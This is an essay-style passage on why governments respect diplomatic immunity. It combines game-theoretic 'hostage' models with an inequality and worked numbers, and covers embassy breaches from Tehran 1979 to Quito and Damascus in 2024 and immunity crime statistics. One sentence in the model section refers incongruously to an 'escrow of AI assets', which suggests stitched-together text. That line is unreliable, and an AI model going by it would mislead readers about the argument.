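A hostage can also fail to secure a promise because the holder misjudges how much the hostage matters to the person who gave him. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman retells the story of King Stephen of England, who gave John Marshal time before he had to surrender his castle and took John's second son, William, as security. John used the time to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen came back and threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he had another son and the equipment to make more. Stephen could not bring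 himself to kill William. Friedman concludes that Stephen had overestimated William's value to his father. The threat was also weak because Stephen was reluctant to kill a child, and John may have counted on that.

The economist Oliver Williamson, who applied the idea to business contracts in 1983, thought a good hostage should matter a lot to the giver but be of little use to the holder. For example, a king who loves his two daughters equally should send the plainer one as a hostage, because the other side will be less tempted to keep her. Diplomats meet this test fairly well, since a captured diplomat is of little use except to trade. An embassy's papers fail it because the host wants to read them. This may be one reason governments have tampered with each other's dispatches far more readily than they have seized each other's ambassadors.

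The hostage theory requires that hosts be physically able to enter embassies and that the law forbid them to. If no host could enter an embassy, the government it belonged to would have nothing at risk there, and could mistreat foreign diplomats at home without worrying about its own diplomats abroad. If the law gave no protection, police might arrest diplomats every week over debts and traffic accidents, and no government could easily tell a hostile seizure from ordinary policing. The law marks the point at which a victim should respond. An embassy is like the jeweller's plate-glass window in a comparison Schelling borrows from the journalist Walter Lippmann, which is easy to break but makes a lot of noise when broken.

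However, the law forbids the most obvious reprisal: a government whose embassy is raided may not raid the offender's embassy in return. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles let an injured state suspend many of its obligations to the wrongdoer, but it must still respect the inviolability of the wrongdoer's diplomats, embassies and archives.

A government might also not want to carry out its threat. Schelling points out that once a threat of mutual harm has failed to deter, carrying it out only adds to the damage. A government can get around this by staking its reputation on following through, or by dividing the threat into small steps that each do it so little harm that others believe it will act. Diplomacy offers many such steps, including expelling one attaché, delaying visas or capping the size of a mission. Most of them are lawful, but they hurt much less than a seizure would.

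### The reactions of other governments

If the host raids one embassy, other countries with embassies in its capital might send their diplomats' families home, cut staff or trust the host less on other matters. Goldsmith and Posner doubt that such reactions do much to sustain a general rule. They think cooperation among many states at once requires assumptions that are "quite strong and usually unrealistic".

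Norman and Trachtman dispute this with a game among many states. They deliberately assume that only the injured state retaliates. If cooperation can survive on that assumption, it can also survive when other states retaliate too, because the violator then has more to lose.

In their model, the effect of having more members depends on the kind of rule. In a shared fishery, each country that limits its catch leaves more fish for a cheat, so a large membership makes cheating more tempting. Cheating on a technical standard becomes less tempting as more countries adopt it, because the standard becomes more useful. If the number of members doesn't affect what each pair of countries gains, the general rule is a collection of two-way rules and is no harder to keep than they are.

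Immunity does not look much like a fishery, because the host in the example would gain one exile from its raid whether 20 or 190 other governments respected immunity. Norman and Trachtman suggest in passing that such rules may even resemble a standard, since having the same arrangements everywhere is convenient.

They also argue that states can use one relationship to support another. Economists have found that companies that compete in several markets can sustain a cartel that would collapse if they competed in only one, because a company that cheats risks punishment in all of them. Two governments may trade, share a river and exchange intelligence as well as ambassadors. If some of these arrangements give both sides more than enough reason to cooperate, the extra incentive can help sustain a weaker one.

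George Downs, a political scientist, and Michael Jones, a mathematician, argued in 2002 that a state has separate reputations in separate fields. A government that breaks a fishing agreement may still be a reliable military ally, and a trade ministry may not care what the police did at an embassy. Norman and Trachtman answer that this argument is about treaties, where states may have accepted only the remedies in the treaty, and that custom has no such limit. Their answer is weaker for diplomatic immunity than for most customary rules, because immunity is now also in a treaty and the International Court of Justice has described diplomatic law as containing its own remedies.

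The two sides also disagree about what it means for law to matter. Goldsmith and Posner argue that states honour customary rules out of self-interest, so a sense of legal obligation explains nothing. Norman and Trachtman call this a false choice, because a rule can change what is in a state's interest. Everyone knows from the rule what counts as a breach, and a state that breaks it may lose some of the benefit of other rules.

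Norman and Trachtman have the stronger logical argument, since a driver who stops at red lights to avoid a fine is still responding to the law. Their evidence about embassies is weaker. Their four worked examples concern lawsuits against foreign states, cross-border pollution, conquest and territorial jurisdiction, and they acknowledge having no statistical data. They fairly point out that Goldsmith and Posner's cases show only that states could have had other motives, not how much any motive contributed. They suggest that surveys or interviews might help.

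### Membership and habit

In the explanations so far, the host weighs gains and losses. Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, offered a different one in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He argued that states form a society when they recognise some common interests, regard themselves as bound by common rules and take part in common institutions. He counted diplomacy as one of these institutions, along with international law, the balance of power, war and management by the great powers. Diplomacy carries messages and reduces friction, but for Bull it also symbolises the society's existence. He noticed that states in every region had adopted old European procedures, some of them quite strange, and thought this showed that they accepted the idea of an international society.

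On this account, a government that seizes an embassy puts its standing as a member in doubt. Standing can matter a great deal to a new government, as it did to Italian princes with doubtful titles who were glad to receive ambassadors. The International Court of Justice used similar language in its 1980 judgment about the hostages in Tehran, when it warned the whole international community that such events undermine "the edifice of law carefully constructed by mankind". Norman and Trachtman cite the passage as recognition that protecting diplomats matters to more than the two states involved, but it could equally support Bull's account.

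A simpler possibility is that hosts keep the promise out of habit. Many foreign ministry officials have lived abroad under the protection of another country's police, or expect to. If a minister proposed to raid an embassy, the legal adviser and the chief of protocol would probably object before anyone had worked out the consequences. Norman and Trachtman accept that norms may work partly by changing what officials and voters want, but they leave this out to keep their model simple.

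Both ideas can explain almost anything, because any host that behaves can be said to have the habit or value its membership, and any host that doesn't can be said to lack it. They are useful only if they yield predictions of their own. They predict that restraint should outlast the incentives for it, at least for a few years. They also predict that violations should be more common when people with no diplomatic background take power, though such people may also expect a short time in office, which would make them more reckless on any theory.

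### A condition for restraint

The value of the channel, repeated exchange and the hostage effect fit into a single inequality. Suppose that:

- g is what the host gains from the breach, which is the exile in the example;
- v is the yearly value to the host of its channel with the other government;
- δ is the weight that the host puts on next year;
- L is the loss that the victim could inflict in return;
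- q is the chance that the victim would dare to inflict it.

A host that raids the embassy gets g now. It loses v next year, which is worth δv today, then v again the year after, worth δ²v, and so on. By the same sum as before, these losses come to δv/(1 − δ). The host must also expect a reprisal that costs it qL on average. It therefore does best to keep its promise when

**g ≤ δv/(1 − δ) + qL**

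Suppose first that the two countries are about equally strong. Let δ be 0.9, which makes δ/(1 − δ) equal to 9. The host would then lose 18 by losing a channel worth 2 a year. If the victim has an 80 per cent chance of inflicting a loss of 5, the expected loss from reprisal is 4. The host would lose 22 in total to gain an exile worth 10, so it keeps its promise.

If the host is much stronger, it has other ways of learning about the weaker country and influencing it, so the channel is worth only 0.5 a year. The weaker country fears the consequences of acting against the host's diplomats, so q falls to 20 per cent. The host would then lose 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 and gain 10 by breaking its promise, so the promise fails. The numbers are invented and the units arbitrary, but changing the numbers one at a time shows which ones determine whether the promise holds.

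| Case | Lost channel, δv/(1 − δ) | Expected reprisal, qL | Total loss | Promise holds against g = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal powers (v = 2, q = 0.8) | 18 | 4 | 22 | Yes |
| Victim afraid to retaliate (v = 2, q = 0.2) | 18 | 1 | 19 | Yes |
| Channel worth little (v = 0.5, q = 0.8) | 4.5 | 4 | 8.5 | No |
| Stronger host (v = 0.5, q = 0.2) | 4.5 | 1 | 5.5 | No |

With these numbers, the stronger host breaks its promise because it has so little use for the channel. The victim's fear of retaliating would not be enough to make the host break it. Schelling similarly argued that many agreements hold only because each side wants to make further agreements.

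Whether a host keeps its promise also depends on its patience. The equal host keeps it as long as δ is at least 0.75, but the stronger host would need a δ of about 0.95, so it has to care much more about the distant future. δ also reflects the government's chance of staying in power. If leaders value next year at 0.95 of this year and think they have a 95 per cent chance of still being in office then, their effective δ is about 0.9. If they expect to fall soon and their δ drops to 0.5, even the equal host would lose only 6 by raiding the embassy, so it would raid.

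The inequality assumes that the channel closes for good, which makes the theory look stronger than it is. Governments usually restore relations eventually, as Norman and Trachtman's objection to the grim trigger suggests. If the equal powers did so after three years, the host would lose about 8.9, less than it would gain from the raid. After a four-year break it would lose about 10.2, slightly more than it would gain, so it would hold back. A victim that wants to deter a breach therefore has to keep relations broken off for longer than may suit it.

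In the unequal case, other governments' reactions could still lead the stronger host to keep its promise. Suppose that 30 other governments also have channels with the host, each worth 0.5 a year to it, and that each government has a 4 per cent chance of cutting its channel after a raid. That adds 5.4 to the host's expected loss and brings it to 10.9, enough to protect the exile. Each government needs to react only slightly, but they may be as afraid of the host as the victim is.

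The weaker country could also try to get more of the stronger one's people or property within its reach. If q stayed at 20 per cent, L would have to rise from 5 to 27.5, and any escrow of AI assets would have to solve the problem of raising it that far. Making a reprisal more certain would be easier, since at a q of 80 per cent, an L of about 7 would be enough.

Strength can also reduce the temptation to break the promise. If a powerful state can get the exile by threatening sanctions or offering aid, it would gain little by raiding the embassy. If g fell to 5, the stronger host would keep its promise. Whether inequality endangers envoys therefore depends on whether, as a state grows stronger, its need for the channel shrinks faster than its gain from a breach, which the formula cannot determine.

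The formula also treats the host as a single decision-maker, but in a real government an interior minister may get the credit for catching the exile while the foreign minister deals with the consequences. If the interior minister decides alone, v may hardly affect the decision.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Most of what happens to embassies does not help us choose between these theories, because two trading partners of similar size, with busy embassies in each other's capitals, would treat each other's diplomats well under all five. The useful cases are those where one of the reasons for restraint is missing.

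Some governments host an embassy from a country where they have none. If they also have few citizens or assets there, yet treat its diplomats as well as those of other countries, mutual hostages can't be the main reason. The clearest comparison comes when a government closes an embassy abroad to save money, because the closure wasn't caused by a quarrel. If the government then treats the other country's diplomats worse, that supports the hostage theory.

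When war breaks out, the diplomatic channel loses most of its value, and both sides can see that normal relations are ending. A host that releases enemy diplomats only in exchange for its own is acting in line with the hostage theory. A host that releases them first, while the enemy still holds the host's diplomats, is more likely to be protecting its reputation or following habit.

Governments' responses to a breach should also help show why hosts keep their promises. If Goldsmith and Posner are right that immunity rests on separate bargains, the victim should retaliate and other governments should carry on as before. If governments with no stake in the quarrel withdraw ambassadors or impose penalties, the host had more to fear than the victim's retaliation. Statements of disapproval are weaker evidence, because a government gives up almost nothing by making them.

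How governments behave in secret helps to show whether they respect embassies out of habit or calculation. A government acting from habit or principle should respect them even when it could cheat undetected, while a calculating one should cheat more when it is unlikely to be caught. The covert interference with dispatches that Denza describes suggests that habit is not the whole explanation. It fits fear of reprisals and concern for reputation about equally well.

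Cabinet papers and interviews could show whether ministers considered a raid and why they decided against it. If they discussed the safety of their own embassy, that would support the hostage theory. If they worried about what allies would think, that would support the reputation theory. If neither source mentioned a raid, the evidence would be harder to interpret, because habit might have kept the idea from occurring to anyone, or the drawbacks might have been too obvious to mention.

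## What happened when states broke the rules

Governments have openly violated each other's embassies several times since 1961. These cases show what excuse the violator gives, whether the victim retaliates against the violator's diplomats, and how serious the consequences are. Iran's revolutionary government went furthest when it made the seizure of an embassy declared policy.

### Tehran, 1979–81

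On 4 November 1979, armed militants overran the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. They were angry that the United States had admitted the former shah, whom Iran's revolution had overthrown that year. The attack lasted about three hours, and no police officer, soldier or official tried to stop it.

The United States took the case to the International Court of Justice. The judges found no proof that Iran had ordered the attack, so they held it responsible for failing to protect the embassy but not for the attack itself. On 17 November, Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of the revolution, decreed that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the shah for trial and returned his property. The Court held that his approval made the militants agents of the state and the occupation an act of Iran.

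Iran's government knew it had a duty to protect foreign missions and was able to do so. When armed attackers captured the US embassy in Tehran in February 1979, Revolutionary Guards promptly arrived with a deputy prime minister and freed the ambassador. The prime minister later sent a letter of regret and offered to pay for the damage. Even in the week of the November seizure, the government acted to protect another country's mission. Militants occupied the Iraqi consulate in Kermanshah that week, and Khomeini told them to leave.

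Iran sent no lawyers to The Hague. Its foreign minister wrote that the hostages were "a marginal and secondary aspect of an overall problem". The problem he meant was 25 years of American interference, including the CIA's part in the 1953 coup. Iranian officials also called the embassy a nest of spies.

The Court replied that these charges would not have been a defence even if proven. Diplomatic law is a self-contained régime, meaning that it sets its own remedies for abuse. Iran could have expelled staff by declaring them persona non grata, or closed the mission, but it had done neither before the attack. If a host could use force whenever it believed diplomats had misbehaved, the rules would hardly bind it, because hosts often believe this.

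The argument works well for spying but less well for what Iran mainly wanted. Expelling every American in Tehran would not have brought back the shah. The Court said only that a refusal to extradite him could not change Iran's obligations, so a host sometimes has to go without a remedy.

According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, the judges split on some points but unanimously ordered Iran to free the hostages and not to put them on trial. Iran ignored the order.

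The United States put pressure on Iran in other ways. It froze Iranian assets worth about $12 billion, according to E-International Relations, an online journal. In April 1980 it broke off relations and expelled Iran's remaining diplomats. It also tried to rescue the hostages by force that month, but the mission failed and eight American servicemen died. The UN Security Council called for the hostages' release, but the Soviet Union vetoed sanctions. In September Iraq invaded Iran, which had to fight with American-built weapons it could no longer buy parts for.

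The shah died in Egypt in the summer of 1980. Algeria later brokered a settlement, and Iran released the last 52 hostages on 20 January 1981, after 444 days. The United States unfroze about $8 billion, but most of it went to repay or secure bank loans, and Iran immediately received just under $3 billion.

Denza thinks the judgment greatly helped the United States to keep international support and secure the release. It may have, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the war and the money. Iran's deposits in American banks served as a hostage in the theorists' sense, although nobody had placed them there for that purpose. They gave the United States something to trade, though they did not prevent the seizure of the embassy.

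Iran suffered badly for keeping the hostages, and it still had no diplomatic relations with the United States decades later. The people who chose to keep them may still have gained. Mehdi Bazargan, the moderate prime minister, resigned the day after the seizure, and Khomeini's supporters tightened their hold on the government. A heavy penalty on a country may not deter its leaders if other people bear most of it.

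### London, 1984

In London, the embassy's own occupants abused the rules. On 17 April 1984, someone inside the Libyan mission fired on a demonstration against Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler. The shots killed Yvonne Fletcher, the policewoman mentioned earlier, and wounded eleven demonstrators.

Libya blamed the British. British police surrounded the Libyan mission but did not go in, and Libyan forces surrounded the British embassy in Tripoli. Britain broke off relations, and ten days after the shooting the Libyans went home. Britain's diplomats also left Tripoli safely.

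This is the clearest example of the hostage effect among the modern cases. A police officer had been murdered, the British public was angry, and armed police were outside the building, but Britain also had people in Libya whom Gaddafi could retaliate against. The law also required restraint, so we cannot tell from this episode whether ministers held back because of the law or because of the risk to those people.

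Relations stayed broken until 1999, when Libya accepted general responsibility for the killing and paid compensation to Fletcher's family. No one had yet been criminally tried for the killing when, in 2021, the High Court in London found a former member of the mission jointly liable in a civil suit brought by one of Fletcher's colleagues.

The killing led to calls for narrower immunity. Parliament passed a law in 1987 that allows ministers to withdraw recognition from misused embassy buildings, but Britain did not try to rewrite the Convention. Denza finds that diplomats' immunities have eroded very little since, because governments widely accept that the Convention already limits immunity to what diplomats need to do their work.

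### Kinshasa, 1998

In 1998, while Ugandan troops were fighting in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Congolese soldiers occupied Uganda's embassy in Kinshasa and threatened and mistreated people there. Congo sued Uganda over the war, and Uganda counter-claimed over the embassy. Congo argued that Uganda had not proved its allegations, but Denza reports that the International Court of Justice upheld the counter-claim in 2005.

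Uganda gained little from winning. In the same judgment, the Court found Uganda's invasion unlawful. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay Congo $325 million and awarded Uganda nothing.

The case fits the prediction that envoys are least safe when governments expect their normal dealings to end. Congo had little use for a diplomatic channel to Uganda, whose army was on Congolese territory, and Uganda was already doing Congo far more harm than any diplomatic reprisal could.

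### Quito, 2024

Jorge Glas, a former vice-president of Ecuador, took refuge in Mexico's embassy in Quito in December 2023. A court had convicted him of corruption in 2017. Another court released him in 2022, but its order was overturned. Mexico granted him asylum, saying he faced political persecution.

Ecuador first used a lawful remedy by declaring Mexico's ambassador persona non grata, according to JURIST's *Mexico files ICJ case against Ecuador over forcible embassy entry* (2024). A day later, on 5 April 2024, Ecuadorian police broke into the embassy and arrested Glas.

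Ecuador argued that Mexico had forfeited its embassy's protection. At the International Court of Justice, it accused Mexico of interfering in Ecuador's affairs by sheltering a convicted fugitive, according to *Mexico and Ecuador face off at the International Court of Justice* (Mexico News Daily). Ecuador may have had a case about the asylum, since Latin American treaty law does not allow embassies to shelter people convicted of ordinary crimes, but this would not excuse the raid. *Reassuring the Inviolability of Diplomatic Premises* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls the raid a straightforward breach because Article 22 protects the premises without qualification.

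As in Tehran, the lawful remedies could not give the host what it wanted. Ecuador could expel the whole embassy, but it had no right to go in and take Glas. Britain faced the same difficulty after Ecuador sheltered Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, in its London embassy in 2012. British officials mentioned the 1987 law, Ecuador protested, and the police waited outside for almost seven years until Ecuador withdrew asylum and let them in. Peru broke off relations with Mexico in November 2025 after Mexico gave asylum in its Lima embassy to Betssy Chávez, a former prime minister of Peru.

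Mexico broke off relations and sued Ecuador on 11 April, but it did not retaliate against Ecuador's embassy. It also asked the Court for emergency measures, which the judges declined to order in May. AméricaEconomía, a business magazine, explains that Ecuador had promised up to three times to respect international law, and that such a public promise can bind the state that makes it. Ecuador meanwhile sued Mexico over its treatment of the Glas case.

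The proceedings have been slow. The International Court of Justice (2024) gave Mexico until April 2025 to submit its written case and Ecuador until January 2026 to answer. The court had still not issued a final ruling at the end of June 2026, according to La República's *México y Ecuador se enfrentan en el Mundial* (2026). El Imparcial was still covering the legal battle in November, in *Batalla legal de México vs Ecuador ante la Corte Internacional* (2026).

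Mexico and Ecuador had not restored relations by the summer of 2026. La República reports that Mexico has no consular service in Ecuador and that the two governments communicate through Switzerland. In June Ecuador's president, Daniel Noboa, said he would like to restore relations and pointed to Mexican companies' investments in his country, according to Xinhua's *Ecuadorian president seeks to restore diplomatic ties with Mexico* (2026). Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, replied in July that Ecuador must first acknowledge the invasion of the embassy and make amends, according to CR Hoy's *México insiste en que Ecuador violó su embajada y el asilo diplomático* (2026).

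Noboa's wish to restore relations suggests that losing the channel has hurt Ecuador. But Ecuador also captured Glas. An Ecuadorian court soon ruled his arrest illegal but kept him in prison because of his earlier convictions. Noboa won re-election in 2025. The penalty was long-lasting, but it came too late to affect the decision and did not undo the gain.

Other governments condemned Ecuador's raid on the Mexican embassy in Quito. In the Organization of American States, 29 members voted to condemn it and only Ecuador voted against. Nicaragua broke off relations with Ecuador, and Venezuela closed its embassy there. This is weak evidence that states other than the victim will also punish a violator, because governments gave up almost nothing by voting, and Nicaragua and Venezuela were already hostile to Ecuador's president, Daniel Noboa.

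### Damascus, 2024

Four days before the raid in Quito, an airstrike destroyed a building in Iran's diplomatic compound in Damascus. Governments and journalists attributed it to Israel. In a UN briefing to the Security Council, *Inviolability of diplomatic and consular premises and personnel must be respected*, Khiari (2024) cited media reports that the strike killed 13 people, seven Iranians and six Syrians. The dead included the general in charge of Iran's covert operations in Syria and Lebanon.

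The legal dispute over Israel's bombing of an Iranian embassy complex in Syria is about whether diplomatic law binds a third state, one that neither sent the mission nor received it. Article 22 of the Vienna Convention begins with the rule that mission premises "shall be inviolable", which could mean that everyone must respect them, but the duties it then lists fall only on the receiving state. Experts quoted in Nepal Page's *Israel bombed an Iranian Embassy complex. Is that allowed?* concluded that the Convention's rules did not bind Israel in Syria.

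A former legal adviser to Pakistan's foreign ministry disagreed in Dawn's *Politics of self-defence* (2024), arguing that customary law also makes missions inviolable and that the strike violated the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. The National Interest's *Amid Israel-Iran Strikes, International Law is Eroding* adds that most governments at the Security Council meeting treated the attack as a violation of the sovereignty of the state that owned the mission, not as a third-state problem.

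The narrower reading fits the Vienna Convention better. Article 40 sets out what third states owe to diplomats travelling through their territory, so the drafters knew how to bind third states when they wanted to. A strike that complies with the Convention can still violate the UN Charter. But if the Charter is the main protection against third states, an attacker can plead self-defence, which does not excuse a host state that enters an embassy.

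Israel's military spokesman said the building was a disguised military headquarters, not a consulate or an embassy. Perhaps Israel did not want to argue that third states are allowed to bomb real consulates, since it has many of its own. The claim also supported a separate argument, that the building was a legitimate military target.

Ordinary diplomatic retaliation was impossible because Iran and Israel had no embassies in each other's capitals. Opinio Juris notes a warning that Israel's embassies were no longer safe from reciprocal attacks. Instead, Iran attacked Israel directly on the night of 13 April with more than 120 ballistic missiles, 170 drones and 30 cruise missiles, according to *Unraveling Norms of Diplomatic Immunity*. The defence research group Finabel (2024) reports that Iran told the UN it was acting in self-defence, partly in response to the attack on its diplomatic premises.

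### Retaliation within the rules

Most governments with a grievance retaliate in ways that the Convention permits. In March 2018 someone used a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia and expelled 23 Russian diplomats who it said were undeclared intelligence officers. Russia denied responsibility, expelled 23 British diplomats and closed Britain's consulate in St Petersburg.

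More than twenty of Britain's allies then expelled over 120 other Russians. The United States expelled 60 of them and also closed Russia's consulate in Seattle. Russia expelled 60 Americans, closed the US consulate in St Petersburg and matched most of the other countries' expulsions roughly one for one.

Goldsmith and Posner doubted that outsiders would do much to uphold a general rule. Outsiders do sometimes accept losses over another country's quarrel. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain's allies expelled Russian diplomats even though they could expect Russia to expel theirs in return. But they were responding to a poisoning, not a violated embassy, and many of them were probably glad of a reason to remove suspected spies.

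Matching the other side's expulsions makes it easy to see when a response is proportionate. The United States and China matched consulate closures in the same way in July 2020. The United States gave China 72 hours to close its Houston consulate, which it accused of spying and stealing research. China denied the charges and ordered the United States to close its consulate in Chengdu. China could have chosen the larger American mission in Hong Kong, so it seems to have been trying to keep the dispute from growing.

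A host state may close a consulate at any time, but it must still protect the building and archives afterwards. US officials forced their way into the Chinese consulate in Houston soon after the deadline for closing it, and China protested that this broke the law on consulates. Chinese officials then entered the US consulate in Chengdu when the Americans left. Even an orderly exchange of penalties can include a possible breach, which the other side may then copy.

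Expulsions are also limited because a government can expel only the diplomats it hosts, and each round leaves both sides with fewer people to negotiate an end to the dispute.

### How violators defended themselves and what they paid

None of these governments claimed that a host may treat envoys however it likes. Libya and Congo disputed the facts, and Israel disputed what the building was. Iran and Ecuador argued that the other side had lost its protection by abusing it. After US troops searched the Nicaraguan ambassador's residence in Panama in 1989, the US government expressed regret. In May 2025, after Israeli soldiers fired warning shots near foreign diplomats visiting Jenin in the West Bank, the army said it regretted the inconvenience and that the group had left its approved route.

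Mattingly found that sixteenth-century rulers also made excuses for breaking the rules. Excuses are easy to make, so one doesn't prove that a government respects the rule, but it does suggest that the government expects others to. Claiming that an embassy forfeited its protection is more dangerous to the rule than falsely denying a violation. A denial leaves the rule unchanged even if other governments accept it, but once they accept that an embassy can forfeit its protection, any host can accuse an embassy of having done so.

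The wronged states rarely responded with the same violation. The United States expelled Iran's diplomats without imprisoning them, Mexico did not raid Ecuador's embassy, and Iran fired at Israel rather than at an Israeli embassy. Respect for the law may be part of the reason. The United States also had to consider what might happen to the hostages if it arrested Iranians, and a state that commits the same breach loses the sympathy it had as the victim.

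This restraint fits poorly with the simplest version of the hostage theory. Iran and Ecuador mainly suffered frozen assets and broken diplomatic relations. Their diplomats abroad were in little danger, and the two governments may have known that.

Punishment was also unreliable. Iran's punishment was severe because it had offended a superpower that held billions of dollars of Iranian money. The ruling against Congo took seven years, and Congo paid nothing. Mexico broke off relations with Ecuador, but Ecuador kept its prisoner. The victim did most of the punishing in each case, so the penalty depended heavily on what the victim could do.

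Famous breaches are a poor sample for judging deterrence. A host government that expects severe punishment will probably leave an embassy alone, so no case arises. Those that go ahead are disproportionately governments that expect a light punishment or do not care. The penalties in the known cases may therefore understate what a typical host would face.

How well a breach is remembered also depends on how it ends. Few people remember the capture of the US embassy in Tehran in February 1979, because the government ended it quickly and apologised. Mobs have attacked many other missions without the host government's approval. In January 2025, as rebels backed by Rwanda took the Congolese city of Goma, crowds in Kinshasa attacked several embassies, including those of Rwanda, France and Uganda, and police used tear gas against them. Denza writes that in most attacks on embassies the host government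 was not complicit and did its best to protect them.

### The charge that immunity shelters criminals

Most of the violators so far have been host states. The opposite complaint is that hosts follow the rules even when this lets serious criminals go free. Rajesh (2026) makes this complaint in *Diplomatic Impunity*, citing Amrit Lugun, an Indian diplomat in France. In 1999 a 17-year-old employee accused him of torture, and hospital staff found knife wounds around her genitals. France could not arrest or try him. Twenty years later India made him its ambassador to Greece.

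The same protection covers officials on short visits, known as special missions. In 2018 the English Court of Appeal held that members of these missions are immune from arrest. The case concerned Mahmoud Hegazy, the chief of staff of Egypt's armed forces, whom opponents accused of torture. Protected buildings can also be used to hide evidence. After the journalist Jamal Khashoggi was murdered in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in 2018, Turkish investigators had to wait days before Saudi Arabia let them in.

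Rajesh argues that the existing remedies are too weak. Sending states rarely waive immunity, though they have in some cases of murder, drug trafficking and dangerous driving. Expulsion is a trivial penalty for torture. Civil suits help some victims. In 2022, for example, the UK Supreme Court allowed a domestic worker to sue a Saudi diplomat over alleged forced labour, by treating the exploitation as a commercial activity outside his official work. Torture would be hard to fit into that exception.

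Rajesh therefore proposes letting hosts arrest serving diplomats for international crimes such as torture and slavery. Some crimes are so grave that any state may try them, wherever they took place, under a power called universal jurisdiction. Rajesh argues that a national court using this power acts on behalf of the international community, and that immunity from the host's domestic courts does not apply. The Court of Appeal's ruling on Hegazy goes against this argument. Rajesh accepts that the power should be used sparingly.

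The usual objection to any exception to diplomatic immunity is that host states would abuse it. The Tehran hostage crisis shows why this is a serious concern. Iranian officials repeatedly threatened to try the hostages, and the International Court of Justice could answer that the Convention forbids any criminal trial of a diplomat. If the Convention had allowed trials for grave crimes, Iran could have accused the hostages of such crimes, and the argument would have shifted to whether its evidence was good enough. An arrest on a false charge would also do harm even if a court later dismissed it, because the host could by then have questioned the ambassador for months.

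Rajesh's exception is narrower than this objection implies, since it would not cover spying. A host that invented a torture charge would also risk having its own diplomats charged in the same way. But that risk is smallest when the sending state is too weak to retaliate, so a small country's ambassador could face a charge that no host would dare to bring against a great power's ambassador.

The case for keeping immunity from arrest is therefore strong, but the harm falls on people like Lugun's employee, who have no part in the bargain between the two governments. Hosts could reduce that harm without gaining a power to arrest. More of them could adopt the US policy on waivers and expulsion, and their courts could interpret the exception for commercial activity broadly, as the UK Supreme Court did. A civil judgment would give the victim some redress without letting the host lock up an ambassador.

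## What counts and experiments show

Official counts of alleged crimes by diplomats cover cases far more ordinary than the famous breaches. In each case, the host's police may have wanted to make an arrest, but diplomatic law prevented it.

### Crimes that hosts did not prosecute

Goldsmith and Posner cite two counts of cases against diplomats that authorities did not pursue. Between August 1982 and February 1988, US authorities knew of 147 alleged criminal cases against diplomats and prosecuted none. In England and Wales, the authorities did not pursue 93 cases in 1954–55, several years before the Vienna Convention.

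The American number comes from the *Study and Report Concerning the Status of Individuals with Diplomatic Immunity* (1988), which the US State Department prepared for Congress. More than 10,000 people in Washington and New York had full immunity at the time, so there were fewer than three known cases a year for every thousand of them. Many of the allegations were of misdemeanours, and prosecutors might have dropped some even if the suspect had been an ordinary resident.

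Some police officers may also have given diplomats more protection than the law required. The State Department worried that officers who understood why immunity mattered, but didn't know its rules, would be "overly generous". It had distributed about 25,000 copies of a guide since the summer of 1987 and was running seminars for police. A total of zero prosecutions therefore reflects caution and ignorance as well as deliberate restraint.

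In October 1987 the Senate passed a bill that would have required a summons whenever someone with immunity was accused of a serious offence. The State Department objected that even issuing a summons would be an exercise of jurisdiction and would appear to conflict with the treaty. The requirement did not become law.

Its report also contains some evidence for Goldsmith and Posner's view that immunity rests on bargains between pairs of states. Consular staff normally have much weaker protection than diplomats, but the United States had agreed to give full criminal immunity, on a reciprocal basis, to the consular staff of five countries and their families. Four were communist states (China, Hungary, Poland and the Soviet Union), and the fifth was the Philippines. The United States presumably wanted the extra protection especially for its own staff in countries whose police and courts it distrusted.

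#### British figures since 2020

Almost every year, Britain publishes a list of alleged offences by people with diplomatic immunity in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The list covers offences that could carry at least 12 months in prison and some others, such as driving without insurance. There were two alleged offences for 2020, three for 2021 and four for 2022 (Hansard, 2023), nine for 2023 (Hansard, 2024) and 17 for 2024 (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2025).

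The increase doesn't necessarily mean that diplomats are behaving worse, because the pandemic kept people at home in 2020 and 2021, and some of the allegations reported in 2024 concerned older events. The 2024 list contains only 17 allegations, including four of modern slavery and five of driving offences. About 26,500 people in Britain have diplomatic immunity or a similar immunity through an international organisation, so that is about six allegations for every 10,000 people.

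These lists don't show how often immunity prevented a prosecution. It would help to know how often the police wanted to go further and the sending state refused. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 Request* (2016) reports this for one year's list of 11 alleged offences. The police wanted waivers in five cases and got one. Britain demanded that two of the 11 suspects leave, two more were permanently withdrawn by their governments, and another left voluntarily.

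So in four cases the police wanted a waiver and did not get one. Four is far fewer than 11, but these cases are better evidence of restraint because the host had shown that it wanted to do more. The British government does not regularly publish the number of such cases. When a member of Parliament asked how many prosecutions immunity had prevented since 2015, Elmore (2025), in *Criminal Proceedings*, answered for the Foreign Office by pointing to the latest list of allegations.

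*Crimes committed by diplomats*, a section that Congress added to the US Code in 1998, requires the State Department to report each year on serious alleged offences by people with full immunity. The department must also report each case in which another government has asked the United States to waive the immunity of an American abroad. Such figures would let readers compare what a government asks of others with what it grants them.

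#### The stun-baton cases

A 2026 dispute in London involved a more powerful sending state and a more public grievance. In May a Chinese embassy staff member allegedly brandished a stun baton at people who had climbed a gate at the site of the proposed new embassy building. In July embassy staff pointed devices, also alleged to be stun batons, at protesters outside the existing embassy, and video spread online.

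The police wanted to interview two people about the July incident and examine the object from the May incident. China refused to waive immunity or inviolability, and the police closed the investigation. On 1 December, *Diplomatic Missions in the United Kingdom* (Winterton, 2026) announced that Winterton, a Foreign Office minister, had summoned the ambassador and told him that Britain would not accept the two people as members of China's mission again. Britain also told China that its missions must not keep weapons that British law prohibits.

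Britain kept to the rules although it was angry, had video of one incident and could have sent police into the embassy. But Britain would also be reluctant to provoke China, which hosts British diplomats. The case would be more informative if the suspects had come from a country with no means of retaliating.

The British lists include small and poor countries, such as Fiji, Guinea and Mongolia. If Britain protected only powerful countries' diplomats, it could have treated these suspects differently. Nothing in the lists suggests that it did, but they don't record how each case ended. They also don't show why Britain held back. A government gains very little from convicting a drunk driver, so even a slight wish to avoid trouble could be enough to restrain it.

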